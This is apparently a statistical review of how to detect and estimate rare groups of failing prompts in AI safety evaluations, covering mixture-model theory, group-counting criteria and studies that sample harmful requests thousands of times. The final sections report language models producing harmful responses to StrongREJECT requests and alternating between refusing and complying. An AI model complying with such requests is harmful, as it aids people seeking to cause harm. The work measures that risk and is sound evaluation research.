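The corrected rate holds when each group has one unknown parameter within a bounded range, the densities vary smoothly with that parameter, and the distributions and their derivatives up to order 2K are linearly independent. Normal groups with a known common variance meet these conditions. Near a mixture of K₀ groups, the best rate for a fit with up to K groups is N^(−1/(4(K − K₀) + 2)). Fitting two groups to scores that nearly form one group therefore gives a rate of N^(−1/6). If the fit has the right number of groups and they are distinct, the rate is N^(−1/2).

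For any fixed mixture, the error of a suitable method eventually falls as N^(−1/2), but this may require an enormous sample. Heinrich and Kahn consider three groups that lie within a small distance of each other. If the groups are ten times closer together, telling two such mixtures apart can take 10 billion times as much data. They advise experimenters who can choose what to measure to pick measurements that separate the groups more, even if this leaves far fewer observations.

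All these rates measure error by the earth mover's distance between the estimated and true distributions of group means, so here too the measured error can be small when the error in w is large. Wu and Yang give a rule for converting the distance into an error in w, but for a group of 1% with a shift of 2, the rule applies only once the distance is below 0.005. A rate also contains an unspecified constant, so an evaluator can't use it to work out how many prompts to collect. That requires calculating the standard error for a plausible mixture, as in the table for the 1% group.

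### Detecting a sparse group

Another branch of theory starts from a known background and asks when an analyst can tell that a very small group exists. Yuri Ingster found the limit for normal scores, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, showed how to reach it without knowing the group's size or shift. Ordinary scores follow N(0, 1) and failing scores follow N(d, 1). As N grows, the failing share shrinks and the shift slowly increases:

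w = N^(−β) and d = √(2r ln N)

A larger β means a rarer group, and a larger r means a larger shift. Detection is possible if r exceeds the detection boundary:

- β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

Above the boundary, the best test's rates of false alarms and misses both approach zero as N grows. Below it, the two rates add up to nearly 100% for every test, which is little better than guessing at random.

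The strongest test for a failing group compares the likelihood of the scores with and without one. When there is no such group, the part of this comparison that is linear in w has variance Nw²(e^(d²) − 1). If this variance is close to zero, adding the group hardly changes the likelihood. Setting Nw²e^(d²) equal to 1 gives the first part of the boundary, r = β − 1/2.

For 10 failing prompts among 10,000, w is 0.001 and β is 3/4. The boundary is then at e^(d²) = 100, or a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations. Most of the evidence comes from scores near 2d, or 4.3, rather than from scores near the failing mean. Failing prompts seldom score that high, but ordinary prompts do so far less often. For even rarer groups, the most informative scores would be higher than any that a sample of this size is likely to contain, so the second part of the boundary requires a larger shift than the first formula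 would.

A group of 1% among 10,000 prompts has β = 1/2, where the boundary is zero. Its 100 members raise the average of all scores by 0.01d, and the standard error of that average is 0.01. If the analyst knows the background mean exactly, a shift of a few standard deviations is enough to detect the group from the average alone.

The boundary is a limit for very large N, and it understates the shift needed in an actual benchmark. If 10 of 10,000 prompts are failing and the shift is exactly 2.1, even the best test has false-alarm and miss rates that add up to at least 35%.

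The test that Donoho and Jin developed is called higher criticism, a name they took from the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would give 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels at once. It starts from the p-value of each prompt, the probability that an ordinary prompt would score at least as high. The statistic is

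HC = maximum over α of √N [share of p-values at or below α − α] / √(α(1 − α))

where α runs from the smallest p-value up to a chosen limit. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 prompts have p-values of 0.0002 or less. Chance would produce two on average, so HC is at least 5.7.

HC is the largest of many values, so it is often above 2 even without a failing group. In theory its typical size approaches √(2 ln ln N), which is 2.1 for 10,000 prompts, but this approximation improves very slowly as N grows. Evaluators should therefore simulate the cutoff for their own N.

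A simpler test uses only the highest score. It has the same boundary as higher criticism for groups with β of 3/4 or more, such as 10 in 10,000, but does slightly worse for larger groups with smaller shifts. For example, with 30 failing prompts among 10,000, the boundary is about 1.6 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.7 for the highest score.

The boundary also shifts when the two groups have unequal variances. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that the spread of the rare group has a surprisingly strong effect on whether a test can detect it. For example, if ordinary and failing scores both have a mean of 0, but their standard deviations are 1 and 2, about 2.3% of failing scores exceed 4, compared with 0.003% of ordinary scores. The failing group can therefore stand out in the upper tail even though its average is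 no higher.

### From detection to an estimate of size

Astronomers had a similar counting problem. The Taiwanese–American Occultation Survey planned to watch 2,000 to 3,000 stars for the brief dips in brightness that occur when small objects beyond Neptune pass in front of them. This meant about 100 billion tests a year, with somewhere between tens and thousands of real events among them. The astronomers wanted to know how many real events there were, even if they couldn't tell which dips were real.

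*Estimating the proportion of false null hypotheses* (Meinshausen and Rice, 2006) gives a lower confidence bound on the rare group's share. For each threshold t, the method takes the share of p-values at or below t, subtracts t (the share expected if every item were ordinary) and an allowance for chance, then divides by 1 − t. The bound is the largest result over all thresholds. This extends the earlier bound, which used a preselected set of severity levels, to all thresholds. Because the allowance covers chance variation at every threshold together, the true share is at least as large as the bound with 95% confidence.

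The method assumes nothing about the failing distribution. If failing scores partly look like ordinary ones, the bound approaches only the smallest compatible share, as Patra and Sen's does. Meinshausen and Rice found that the allowance should be proportional to √(t(1 − t)). A constant allowance is too large at small t, where the evidence for a rare group lies. In their simulations, it missed a group of 10 in 1,000 even when the shift was very large. With the better allowance, the bound is above zero exactly when higher criticism with a matching cutoff detects a group.

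A positive bound can still be far below the true share. For normal scores, Meinshausen and Rice's bound approaches the full share only if r is greater than 2β − 1, a stricter condition than the one for detection. With 10 failing prompts among 10,000, this requires a shift of about 3.0. With 10 among 1,000, the formula gives 2.1. In their simulations, however, the bound reached a substantial part of the true share only when the shift was larger than about 3, so the theoretical limit again understated the shift needed in a sample of realistic size.

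Cai, Jin and Low (2007), in *Estimation and confidence sets for sparse normal mixtures*, showed that under the stronger assumption that all failing scores follow N(d, 1), an analyst can estimate w wherever the group is detectable, with a relative error that approaches zero as N grows. The method uses the shares of scores below two thresholds. At each threshold, the difference between the background's share and the observed share equals w times a known function of d. Dividing one difference by the other cancels w, so the analyst can solve for d and then use either difference to calculate w.

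Replacing the two true shares with their sample values often gives a poor estimate, because the best thresholds depend on the unknown w and d. Cai and colleagues therefore adjust each observed share to lower the estimate of w, by enough to allow for sampling error. They repeat this for many pairs of thresholds and keep the largest estimate, which is a lower confidence bound on w. The bound remains valid if the failing prompts have different shifts, as long as all the shifts are positive.

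If the shifts can differ, an upper bound on w again requires a stricter definition of a failing prompt, in this case one that sets a minimum shift. Without that minimum, w could be 100%, with most of the shifts too small to notice.

In one simulation, Cai and colleagues used 10 million scores, about 1,000 of them from the rare group, whose scores were shifted by about 4. The table compares their bound with Meinshausen and Rice's over 3,500 runs, each divided by the true share.

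| Allowed chance of exceeding the true share | Method | Average bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Cai and colleagues | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 5% | Meinshausen and Rice | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| 25% | Cai and colleagues | 0.65 | 4.8 |
| 25% | Meinshausen and Rice | 5.6 | 1,113 |

At the 5% level, both methods' estimates averaged little more than half of the true share, despite the large sample and large shift. Both exceeded the true share in fewer than 0.3% of runs, so they were more conservative than necessary. At the 25% level, the older method occasionally failed badly because it divides by 1 − t, which magnifies chance variation when t is close to 1. Cai and colleagues suggest omitting the division, which makes the bound slightly more conservative. Meinshausen and Rice themselves recommend considering only thresholds between 1/N and 1 − 1/N.

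The theory gives three shifts for a group of 10 among 10,000. For comparison, the last column of this table shows how often a test based only on the highest score would detect the group at this sample size, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Task | Shift required in theory | Detection by the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the group, or estimate its size if failing scores follow N(d, 1) | 2.1 | 16% |
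| Estimate its size without a model of the failing scores | 3.0 | About 60% |
| Name its members | 3.7 | 94% |

Identifying individual failing prompts is still unreliable at a shift of 3.7. A list of all prompts with a membership probability above 50% would contain about five of the ten failing prompts and one ordinary prompt.

Even when the two groups' scores are completely separated, the estimate of w, the failing share of the prompt population, is uncertain because the number of failing prompts in a random sample varies by chance. Its relative standard error is at least about 1/√(Nw), which is 32% with 10 failing prompts, however large the shift.

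### A background tail that nobody knows exactly

Higher criticism and both lower bounds require p-values from an exactly known background distribution, which evaluators rarely have for safety scores. Suppose that every ordinary prompt has a 2% risk of an unsafe response and the evaluators collect 20 responses to each. The number of unsafe responses per prompt has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.63, so a prompt with three unsafe responses lies 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores were normal, we would expect only 0.2 of 10,000 ordinary prompts to have three or more unsafe responses, but under the correct binomial distribution we would expect 71. An evaluator who used normal p-values would therefore find overwhelming evidence of a failing group even if there were none.

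Binomial p-values solve this problem. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived the detection boundary for general distributions, including backgrounds that aren't normal. The boundary depends on how much more likely a score is under the failing distribution than under the background, at a suitable point in the background's tail. They also proved that higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions. But the analyst must still know the background's tail. If ordinary prompts have risks between 0% and 5%, more of them will reach three unsafe responses than if they all had the average risk, and binomial p-values for a single risk will again be too small.

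When the group is small, a very small error in the assumed distribution of ordinary scores can have a larger effect than the group itself. In the earlier example of 10 failing prompts among 10,000, with a shift of 2.1, the failing prompts raise the expected number of scores above any threshold by at most 0.6 standard errors. If the ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1.01 instead of the assumed 1, the expected number above some thresholds rises by 0.8 standard errors. To estimate the standard deviation to within 1%, an evaluator would need about 5,000 prompts confirmed as ordinary, even if their scores were normally distributed.

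Efron proposed estimating the background's mean and variance from the scores under study instead of taking them from theory. Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, examined when this works if all scores have normal noise with the same variance and each non-background item can be shifted by any amount. They proved that an analyst with enough data can estimate the variance if background items are in the majority, and the mean if they exceed half of the N items by much more than √N. Both conditions hold easily when the failing group is rare. The method corrects a wrong mean or variance, but the proof assumes normal noise, and the method can't correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the tail.

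### Prompts that fail together

The standard errors and confidence bounds also assume that prompts are independent. Kotekal and Gao illustrate the danger of this assumption with scores that share one random factor. If any two ordinary scores have correlation ρ, each score can follow N(0, 1) by itself while the shared factor shifts all of them by √ρ times its value. The scores then have variance 1 − ρ around the shifted mean.

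Even a correlation of 0.01 can substantially change the number of high scores. If the shared factor is one standard deviation above its mean, all ordinary scores rise by 0.1. Among 10,000 of them, the expected number above 2 increases from 228 to 281, which looks like an excess of 3.6 standard errors. If the factor is one standard deviation below its mean, the number falls to about 174, which could hide a real group. In an evaluation, a judge who was slightly too strict or too lenient throughout could have this effect. Estimating the background from the same scores corrects for a single shared factor, because the ordinary scores still form one normal distribution, only shifted and slightly narrower.

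A standard error that treats prompts as independent is too small when many of them share a template. Evaluators often write prompts by changing a few words in a template, and a model may fail on every version of one template and on none of another. Suppose that 10,000 prompts come from 500 templates with 20 versions each, and that all versions of a template belong to the same group. A failing group of 1% then consists of about five templates instead of 100 independent prompts. The relative standard error of w, the group's estimated share of the prompts, is at least about 45% instead of 10%, even if the groups' scores don't overlap.

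## How many groups there are

Fitting two components to scores from a single group still produces two means and a value of w. Before interpreting w, an analyst needs evidence that K, the number of groups, is at least two. The usual tests and criteria provide that evidence only if the assumed component shapes are right.

### Testing one group against two

The natural test uses the likelihood ratio statistic:

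λ = 2 × (highest log-likelihood with two groups − highest log-likelihood with one)

In ordinary problems, if the simpler model is true, λ follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each extra unknown. This rule assumes that only one set of parameter values gives the true distribution, and that none of these values is at the edge of its allowed range. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) explains why mixtures violate both conditions. A mixture can describe a single group by setting w to 0, which is at the edge of its range, and the second component's mean then has no effect on the distribution. It can also describe a single group by making the two means equal, in which case w can have any value.

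The edge alone is easy to correct for. If the analyst knows both component distributions and only w is unknown, the best-fitting w is 0 in half of large samples from a single group, which makes λ 0 as well. In the other half, λ follows the usual chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. So the value that λ exceeds by chance in 5% of samples falls from 3.84 to 2.71.

The undefined mean is a more serious problem. In 1985, John Hartigan studied a test of N(0, 1) against a mixture of N(0, 1) and a second normal group at an unknown position t. He showed that when the scores come from N(0, 1), λ has no limiting distribution, because it grows without bound as the number of scores, N, grows. The fit can place the second group wherever chance has produced a few too many scores. Positions about three standard deviations apart give almost independent chances to find such an excess, and the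 number of usable positions grows roughly as √(ln N). The square of the largest of k independent standard normal values is about 2 ln k, so λ grows roughly as ln ln N. Hartigan conjectured this rate, and others later proved it (Shi and Drton, 2024, *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*).

The growth is extremely slow, since ln ln N is 1.9 for a thousand scores and 2.6 for a million. Limiting positions to a bounded range stops the growth when there is truly one group. But *On a surprising behavior of the likelihood ratio test in non-parametric mixture* (2025) proves that the test statistic can diverge even within a bounded range if the test allows any distribution of positions and the true positions form a continuum.

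In simulations from 1988 of normal groups with an unknown common variance, λ roughly followed a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which gives a 5% cutoff of 6.0. This cutoff may be too low for small and moderate samples. When each group has its own variance, the cutoff depends on the smallest variance the analyst allows. Shi and Drton cite simulations in which the distribution of λ lay between the chi-squared distributions with four and five degrees of freedom when variances had to exceed 10⁻⁶, and between those with five and six when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰. The corresponding 5% cutoffs range from 9.5 to 12.6.

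Counts of unsafe responses are easier to handle. With m responses per prompt, there are only m + 1 possible counts, and no mixture can fit better than the observed share of prompts at each count. So if all prompts have the same risk, λ can't exceed a goodness-of-fit statistic with m − 1 degrees of freedom. But the chi-squared approximation for that statistic requires several expected prompts at every count, and when failures are rare, almost no prompts have high counts.

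### How much evidence a rare group provides

In the earlier example, the failing group is 1% of the prompts and its scores are shifted by two standard deviations, with both groups normal and equal in variance. The log-likelihood of the true mixture exceeds that of the best single normal curve by an average of only about 0.8 with 1,000 prompts, and by 7.7 with 10,000.

Some remedies for the irregular test cancel this small gain. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* describes one that adds c ln[4w(1 − w)] to the log-likelihood, where c is a constant the analyst chooses. This keeps w away from 0 and 1 and gives λ a simple limiting distribution again. But with c = 1, the penalty at w = 0.01 is 3.2, about as much evidence as 4,200 prompts provide. Wang and Yang similarly object that methods that penalise mixing weights directly may overlook small groups.

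### The parametric bootstrap

The parametric bootstrap replaces the missing chi-squared table with simulation:

1. Fit one group and two groups to the N scores, and compute λ.
2. Draw many artificial samples of N scores from the fitted one-group model.
3. Fit both models to each artificial sample and compute its λ.
4. Take the share of artificial values that are larger than the observed one as the p-value.

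In 1987, Geoffrey McLachlan proposed using simulation to set the cutoffs for tests of how many groups a mixture has. *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) proved that these cutoffs are correct in large samples for a test of one group against a general mixture, and *Testing the Order of Multivariate Normal Mixture Models* (2019) proved a similar result for normal mixtures. In smaller samples, the p-value is biased because the simulation uses parameters estimated from the same data (Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert, *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, 2018). A second layer of simulation can correct the bias, but it takes a lot of computation.

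A test by Larry Wasserman, Aaditya Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan needs neither simulation nor a large sample. The analyst fits two groups to half of the scores, then divides the likelihood of that fixed fit on the other half by the highest likelihood a one-group model can reach there. If there is one group, this ratio averages at most 1, so it exceeds 20 in at most 5% of samples. Although the test splits the data, Shi and Drton proved that, for Hartigan's problem, it can detect differences of the same order of size as the ordinary likelihood ratio test can.

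Both tests check whether one distribution of the assumed shape is enough to describe the scores. If that shape is normal and the real scores are skewed, correctly rejecting a single normal distribution is not evidence of a second group.

### BIC and priors on the number of groups

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges each model for its unknowns:

BIC = −2 × highest log-likelihood + (number of unknowns) × ln N

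The analyst computes BIC for each K and chooses the K with the lowest value. A second normal group with the same variance adds two unknowns, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than ln N, which is 6.9 for 1,000 prompts and 9.2 for 10,000. In the example, BIC would therefore almost always miss the 1% group with 1,000 prompts and in about half of samples with 10,000. With 20,000 prompts, the gain in log-likelihood averages 15 and usually exceeds the required 9.9.

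Christine Keribin proved in 2000 that BIC selects the true K in large enough samples, provided that the component densities are smooth and the candidates include the true K. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) proves the same under much weaker conditions for a modified BIC, which multiplies the penalty by a factor that grows very slowly with N. In one version the factor stays at 1 until N reaches about 3.8 million, so in practice this version selects the same K as BIC. Penalties smaller than BIC's can also work. *Consistent order estimation and minimal penalties* (2010) shows that any penalty that grows faster than ln ln N but slower than N is enough, as is a large enough multiple of ln ln N, but smaller penalties are not. The older Akaike criterion, whose penalty per unknown parameter does not grow with N, tends to overestimate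 K.

A Bayesian analyst can instead give K a prior distribution and compute its posterior. The posterior probability of each K depends on its prior probability and on the likelihood averaged over all parameter values. This averaging already penalises unnecessary components, because most parameter values of a larger model fit badly. Agostino Nobile proved in 1994 that if the component shapes are right, the posterior probability of the true K approaches 1 as the data grow. BIC began as an approximation to this calculation, but Wang and Yang explain that it penalises unnecessary components too heavily, because many different parameter values describe the same distribution when a model has more components than it needs.

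The methods can disagree on real data. Maroufy and Marriott report that, for acidity measurements from 155 lakes in Wisconsin, a bootstrap test supported two components at the 5% level and three at the 10% level, while a Bayesian analysis supported every number from two to six about equally. They also cite David Donoho's 1988 result that near any distribution there are others with arbitrarily many components that a given sample can't distinguish from it. Data alone can therefore give a lower bound on the number of components, but never an upper bound.

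### When the component shape is slightly wrong

In *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) drop the assumption that the component shapes are right. They assume instead that no finite mixture of the chosen shape matches the true distribution exactly, though mixtures with enough components come arbitrarily close. If the prior allows any number of components K, the posterior probability of each finite K then tends to zero as the data grow. The result covers normal components with unknown means and variances, and it holds however small the error in the shape is.

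The proof starts from the fact that the posterior concentrates around the true distribution as data accumulate. For any fixed k, however, mixtures with at most k components can't get arbitrarily close to that distribution. If they could, some sequence of them would converge to it. If the parameters in that sequence stayed within bounds, some of the mixtures would converge to a limit that also had at most k components. This limit would equal the true distribution, contradicting the assumption that no such mixture does. If instead the parameters of a component with non-negligible weight went out of bounds, that component would either flatten out or collapse to a spike, and the mixtures couldn't converge to an ordinary density. Mixtures with k or fewer components therefore stay at least some minimum distance from the true distribution, and their posterior probability goes to zero.

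The same reasoning applies to BIC. When the assumed component shape is wrong, adding a component improves the fit by some fixed amount per prompt. The total gain is proportional to N, while the penalty grows only as ln N, so the gain eventually exceeds the penalty. Nguyen and Nguyen prove that in this case BIC eventually selects a value of K that gives the best possible fit, but it isn't guaranteed to select the smallest such value. Celeux and colleagues report that on real data BIC often selects many components, or even the highest number considered.

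Cai and colleagues simulated up to 10,000 scores from one or two groups and fitted normal mixtures to them. When the groups were normal, the posterior settled on the right number. When the groups had a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the posterior favoured more and more components as the number of scores grew. Replacing 1% of the data from two normal groups with Laplace scores caused the same growth. That 1% was centred well below the other scores, so it formed a small third group, but the theorem implies that the posterior wouldn't settle on three components either.

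The effect also appeared in measurements of gene activity in 3,008 cells from mouse brains. With 100 cells, the posterior favoured the known number of cell types, but it moved to higher numbers as the sample grew. A set of 203 human lung samples showed a similar pattern. The posterior was fairly concentrated at each sample size, so an analyst who saw the result for only one size would have had no sign that the number would change with more data.

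Capping the number of components, K, does not help, because under mild conditions the posterior then concentrates on the cap. When the data came from two Laplace groups and the prior allowed one to six components, the posterior concentrated on six.

These results concern unlimited data, and Cai and colleagues accept that the posterior may still be useful in a finite sample. How much data it takes for the problem to appear depends on how far the assumed shape is from the true one.

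Dirichlet process mixtures are Bayesian models that assume infinitely many components, only some of which appear in any sample. Analysts often use the number that appear as an estimate of K. Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison showed in 2013 and 2014 that this estimate does not converge to the true number as the sample grows, even when the component shapes are right. They later recommended a finite mixture with a prior on K, but Cai and colleagues then showed that this model fails when the shapes are wrong.

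A Dirichlet process is especially unsuitable for showing that a rare group exists, because its prior already includes small clusters. When the precision parameter is 1, a common setting, 1,000 prompts form 7.5 clusters on average under the prior, and about three of these have ten or fewer members.

### How skewed scores create a failing group

Severity scores from a single group of prompts might follow a moderately skewed distribution, such as a gamma distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. An analyst who assumes two normal groups with equal variance has four unknowns, and exactly one such mixture has the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis as these scores. It has a background group with 91% of the prompts and a mean of 8.9, and a "failing group" with 9% of the prompts and a mean of 21.1. The standard deviation within each group is 3.5, so the two means are almost 3.5 standard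 deviations apart, even though all the prompts belong to one group.

With 1,000 prompts, this mixture has a log-likelihood about 44 higher than the best single normal curve, and BIC selects two groups if the gain is more than 6.9. Usually, 200 prompts would be enough. Per prompt, the evidence for this false group is more than 50 times as strong as the evidence for the real 1% group with a shift of 2. A single group with a skewness of 0.1, which is far too little to see in a histogram, would provide about as much evidence for a second normal component as that real group does.

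Safety scores are particularly prone to this error because they are bounded and most prompts score near the lower limit. Suppose every prompt has the same 2% risk and each score is the average of 20 responses. The scores then have a skewness of 1.5. Matching the same four quantities with two normals puts 11% of prompts in a failing group with an average failure rate of 9.6%, against 1.1% for the others. Binomial components avoid this mistake, but severity ratings have no equally natural choice of distribution.

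Psychologists have argued about the same problem. In 2003, Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran simulated individual growth curves from a single population with non-normal measurements, and the usual criteria favoured two groups over one. Bengt Muthén replied that analysts should test their groups against theory and outside information, such as background variables and later outcomes. Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly objected that no model is literally true, so a mixture can be a useful summary without real groups behind it. That defence works for describing the distribution, but not for estimating how many prompts share a particular failure, because w then has to refer to an actual set of prompts. Muthén's advice is more useful here, since an evaluator can read the high-scoring prompts and check whether they have anything in common.

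### Remedies and what they cost

Celeux and colleagues describe ways to avoid counting one odd-shaped group as several. Analysts can use skewed or heavy-tailed components, which often give a more accurate count than normal ones, although Cai and colleagues' theorem still applies to any remaining error in the assumed shape. Analysts can also fit many normal components and merge those that overlap.

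A related criterion, the integrated complete-data likelihood (ICL), also penalises overlap between groups. It subtracts both BIC's penalty and the uncertainty of the group memberships from the log-likelihood. With two groups, this uncertainty is the sum of −tᵢ ln tᵢ − (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − tᵢ) over all prompts, where tᵢ is the probability that prompt i belongs to a given one of the groups. For 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, BIC slightly favoured three normal components, one of which only improved the fit to the shape of an obvious cluster, while ICL clearly favoured two.

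The next table shows how the two criteria would treat the false group in the gamma example and two real groups, with 1,000 prompts in each case. The figures for the false group are for the mixture with matching moments.

| True situation | Gain in log-likelihood from a second normal group | Extra amount that ICL subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| One skewed group | 44 | 79 |
| 1% failing group, shift of 2 | 0.8 | 37 |
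| 1% failing group, shift of 4 | 26 | 8 |

ICL correctly rejects the false group and accepts the real one when the shift is 4. But it also rejects the real group when the shift is 2, and more prompts would not change this, because the gain and the subtracted amount both grow in proportion to N.

Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed a coarsened posterior in 2019. It allows for a slightly wrong shape by assuming only that the model produced data close to the observed data, rather than exactly those data. In its simplest form, the analyst raises the likelihood to the power α/(α + N), so that any number of prompts counts as at most α. To suppress the false group in the gamma example by BIC's standard, α would have to be about 100. But with only 100 prompts' worth of evidence, the gain from the real 1% group with a shift of 4 is just 2.6, which is also too little to support a second component.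 A single tolerance can't distinguish a small group from a small error in shape if both change the distribution by similar amounts.

Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen showed in 2011 that analysts can deliberately fit too many components and let the prior shrink the weights of the surplus ones toward zero. The prior on the weights is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter e₀ controls how readily weights approach zero. If each component has r unknowns and e₀ is below r/2, the total weight of the surplus components tends to zero as the data grow. For normal components with unknown means and variances, r is 2, so the threshold is 1. For samples of ordinary size, Celeux and colleagues recommend much smaller values, such as 0.001.

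This result, too, requires the right component shapes. In a finite sample, the prior can determine whether a small group appears. Celeux and colleagues fitted four normal components to measurements of enzyme activity, although three fit about equally well. With e₀ = 4, the extra component split the largest cluster into parts of 38% and 23%. With e₀ = 0.5, it became a group at the highest values with 1.2% of the weight. The fitted curve was almost identical to the one with three components, so the data gave little reason to believe in this small group. An evaluator who found a similar group in AI evaluation scores could easily report it as a rare failure mode.

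### Peaks are not components

Counting the peaks, or modes, in a histogram can miss groups, because two groups can easily produce a single peak. For two normal groups of equal size and variance, the combined density has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart.

A small group must lie much farther away because its peak has to rise above the sloping tail of the larger one:

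| Share of the smaller group | Separation needed for a second peak (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 4.7 |

At these separations the second peak barely exists, and a histogram of a few thousand scores would rarely show it clearly. Chance can also produce extra peaks in a sample from a single group.

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, suggest modelling success rates over repeated trials with one Beta distribution for each visible mode. This rule would miss a 1% group three standard deviations above the rest. It can also give too many components, because a single Beta distribution with both parameters below 1 has peaks at both 0 and 1.

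### Counting groups from repeated scores

With two scores for each prompt, an analyst can count groups without assuming a shape for either score's distribution. Suppose a judge rates two independent responses to each prompt from 1 to 5, and the analyst makes a five-by-five table of the first rating against the second. If all prompts have the same distribution of ratings, the two ratings are independent, and every row of the table has the same proportions. The table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, is then 1. Each further group can add at most 1 to the rank.

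*Estimation of the Number of Components of Non-Parametric Multivariate Finite Mixture Models* (Kwon and Mbakop, 2019) turns this into an estimator that also works for continuous scores. The estimator computes the singular values of the table, or of its continuous equivalent. Without sampling error, the number of nonzero singular values would equal the rank. Sampling error makes the zero values slightly positive, so the estimator counts only values above a threshold. With enough data, this count equals the true K if the groups' score distributions are linearly independent, and is a lower bound on K otherwise.

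Small groups are again the hardest to count. Kwon and Mbakop give an example in which the groups' scores don't overlap and the singular values equal the groups' shares. A 1% group then contributes a singular value of only 0.01, and an estimator with a threshold above that would miss the group.

Pass/fail scores give a two-by-two table, whose rank is at most 2, so they can show only that prompts differ in risk. As in the earlier examples with two responses per prompt, the evidence is an excess of double failures, which either separate groups or a continuous spread of risks can produce.

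## Whether real failures form a group or a continuum

An evaluator who searches for a failing group assumes that prompt risks cluster around a few values. The risks may instead form a continuum from almost 0 to almost 1, in which case w depends on where the evaluator sets the cutoff for failure. The best evidence comes from studies that give a model the same prompt many times.

### Harmful requests repeated 10,000 times

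In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The requests were plainly worded, with no tricks to get around safety training. Each model first answered each request once greedily, choosing the most probable word at every step. It then answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities. A language-model judge scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and responses scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

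| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking depended on the number of responses per request. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 responses.

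If Llama-3.1-8B had a failing group of 1.6% and never failed on other requests, it would have failed at least once on only 1.6% of all requests, even after 10,000 responses to each. This comparison is rough because a greedy response is not a random draw at a temperature of 1. Two groups could still produce the 74.0% if the other requests had a very small risk of failure, but the share of requests with a failure would then stay almost flat for the first hundred responses and rise steeply later. Angell and colleagues found a steady increase in all five models, which better fits risks spread over many orders of magnitude.

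The estimates for single requests are also far apart. Phi-4's estimated risk is about 5 in a trillion on one request and 9 in 10 million on another. These estimates come from importance sampling, which draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them.

Rewording a request can move it from one end of this range to the other. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 variants of each of 309 requests. The variants generally kept the original meaning and weren't attempts to get around safety training, but they often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the riskiest variant raised Phi-4's estimated risk from 9 in 10 million to 19%. A group of prompts on one topic can therefore include both very low and very high risks.

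Some of the recorded failures may be false alarms by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one response in 10,000, a model that never failed would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo-3-7B had recorded failures on 17.9% of requests, so a false-alarm rate that was the same for every request and model could be at most about 1 in 50,000. That rate is too low to account for Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%. But the rate may differ between models because they word their responses differently.

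These results also don't describe ordinary use, because the 74.0% is a share of StrongREJECT's requests, which a safe model should refuse, and not of the prompts that users send. Angell and colleagues note that a typical safe prompt has a negligible chance of producing the sycophancy or invented facts that they measured in another experiment, and they leave estimating risk on realistic user prompts to later work. Suppose one user prompt in 1,000 resembles the StrongREJECT requests and the model never fails on the rest. The population of user prompts would then have two groups, with a continuum of risks inside the smaller one.

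### From three responses to a hundred

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* tested four models on about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark. With three responses per prompt at a temperature of zero, 81.7% of prompt–model pairs had no failures, and the average failure rate was 14.4%.

Together, these two figures show how concentrated the failures were. All of them came from the other 18.3% of pairs, which must have failed in 79% of their responses on average. If every pair had the same 14.4% risk of failure, only 63% of pairs would have had no failures, and the rest would have failed in 39% of their responses on average.

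This looks like a distinct failing group, but the temperature setting could have caused much of the split. A model mostly repeats itself at temperature zero, so a prompt that fails 30% of the time at a higher temperature may fail every time or not at all. The figures also pool four models, one with a failure rate of 31.9% and three with rates of about 7% to 11%.

The study then collected 100 responses per prompt at a temperature of zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Many prompts that had looked safe occasionally produced failures, and some models alternated between refusing a request and complying with it. For most prompts, the estimated risk stabilized only after 20 to 50 responses. Failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores.

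*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports results for the same four models on about 90 prompts. For every model, the share of prompts without a failure was lower with more responses per prompt. This is weak evidence about the distribution of risk, because extra responses give each prompt more chances to fail. The drop rules out little more than a population in which every risk is exactly 0 or 1.

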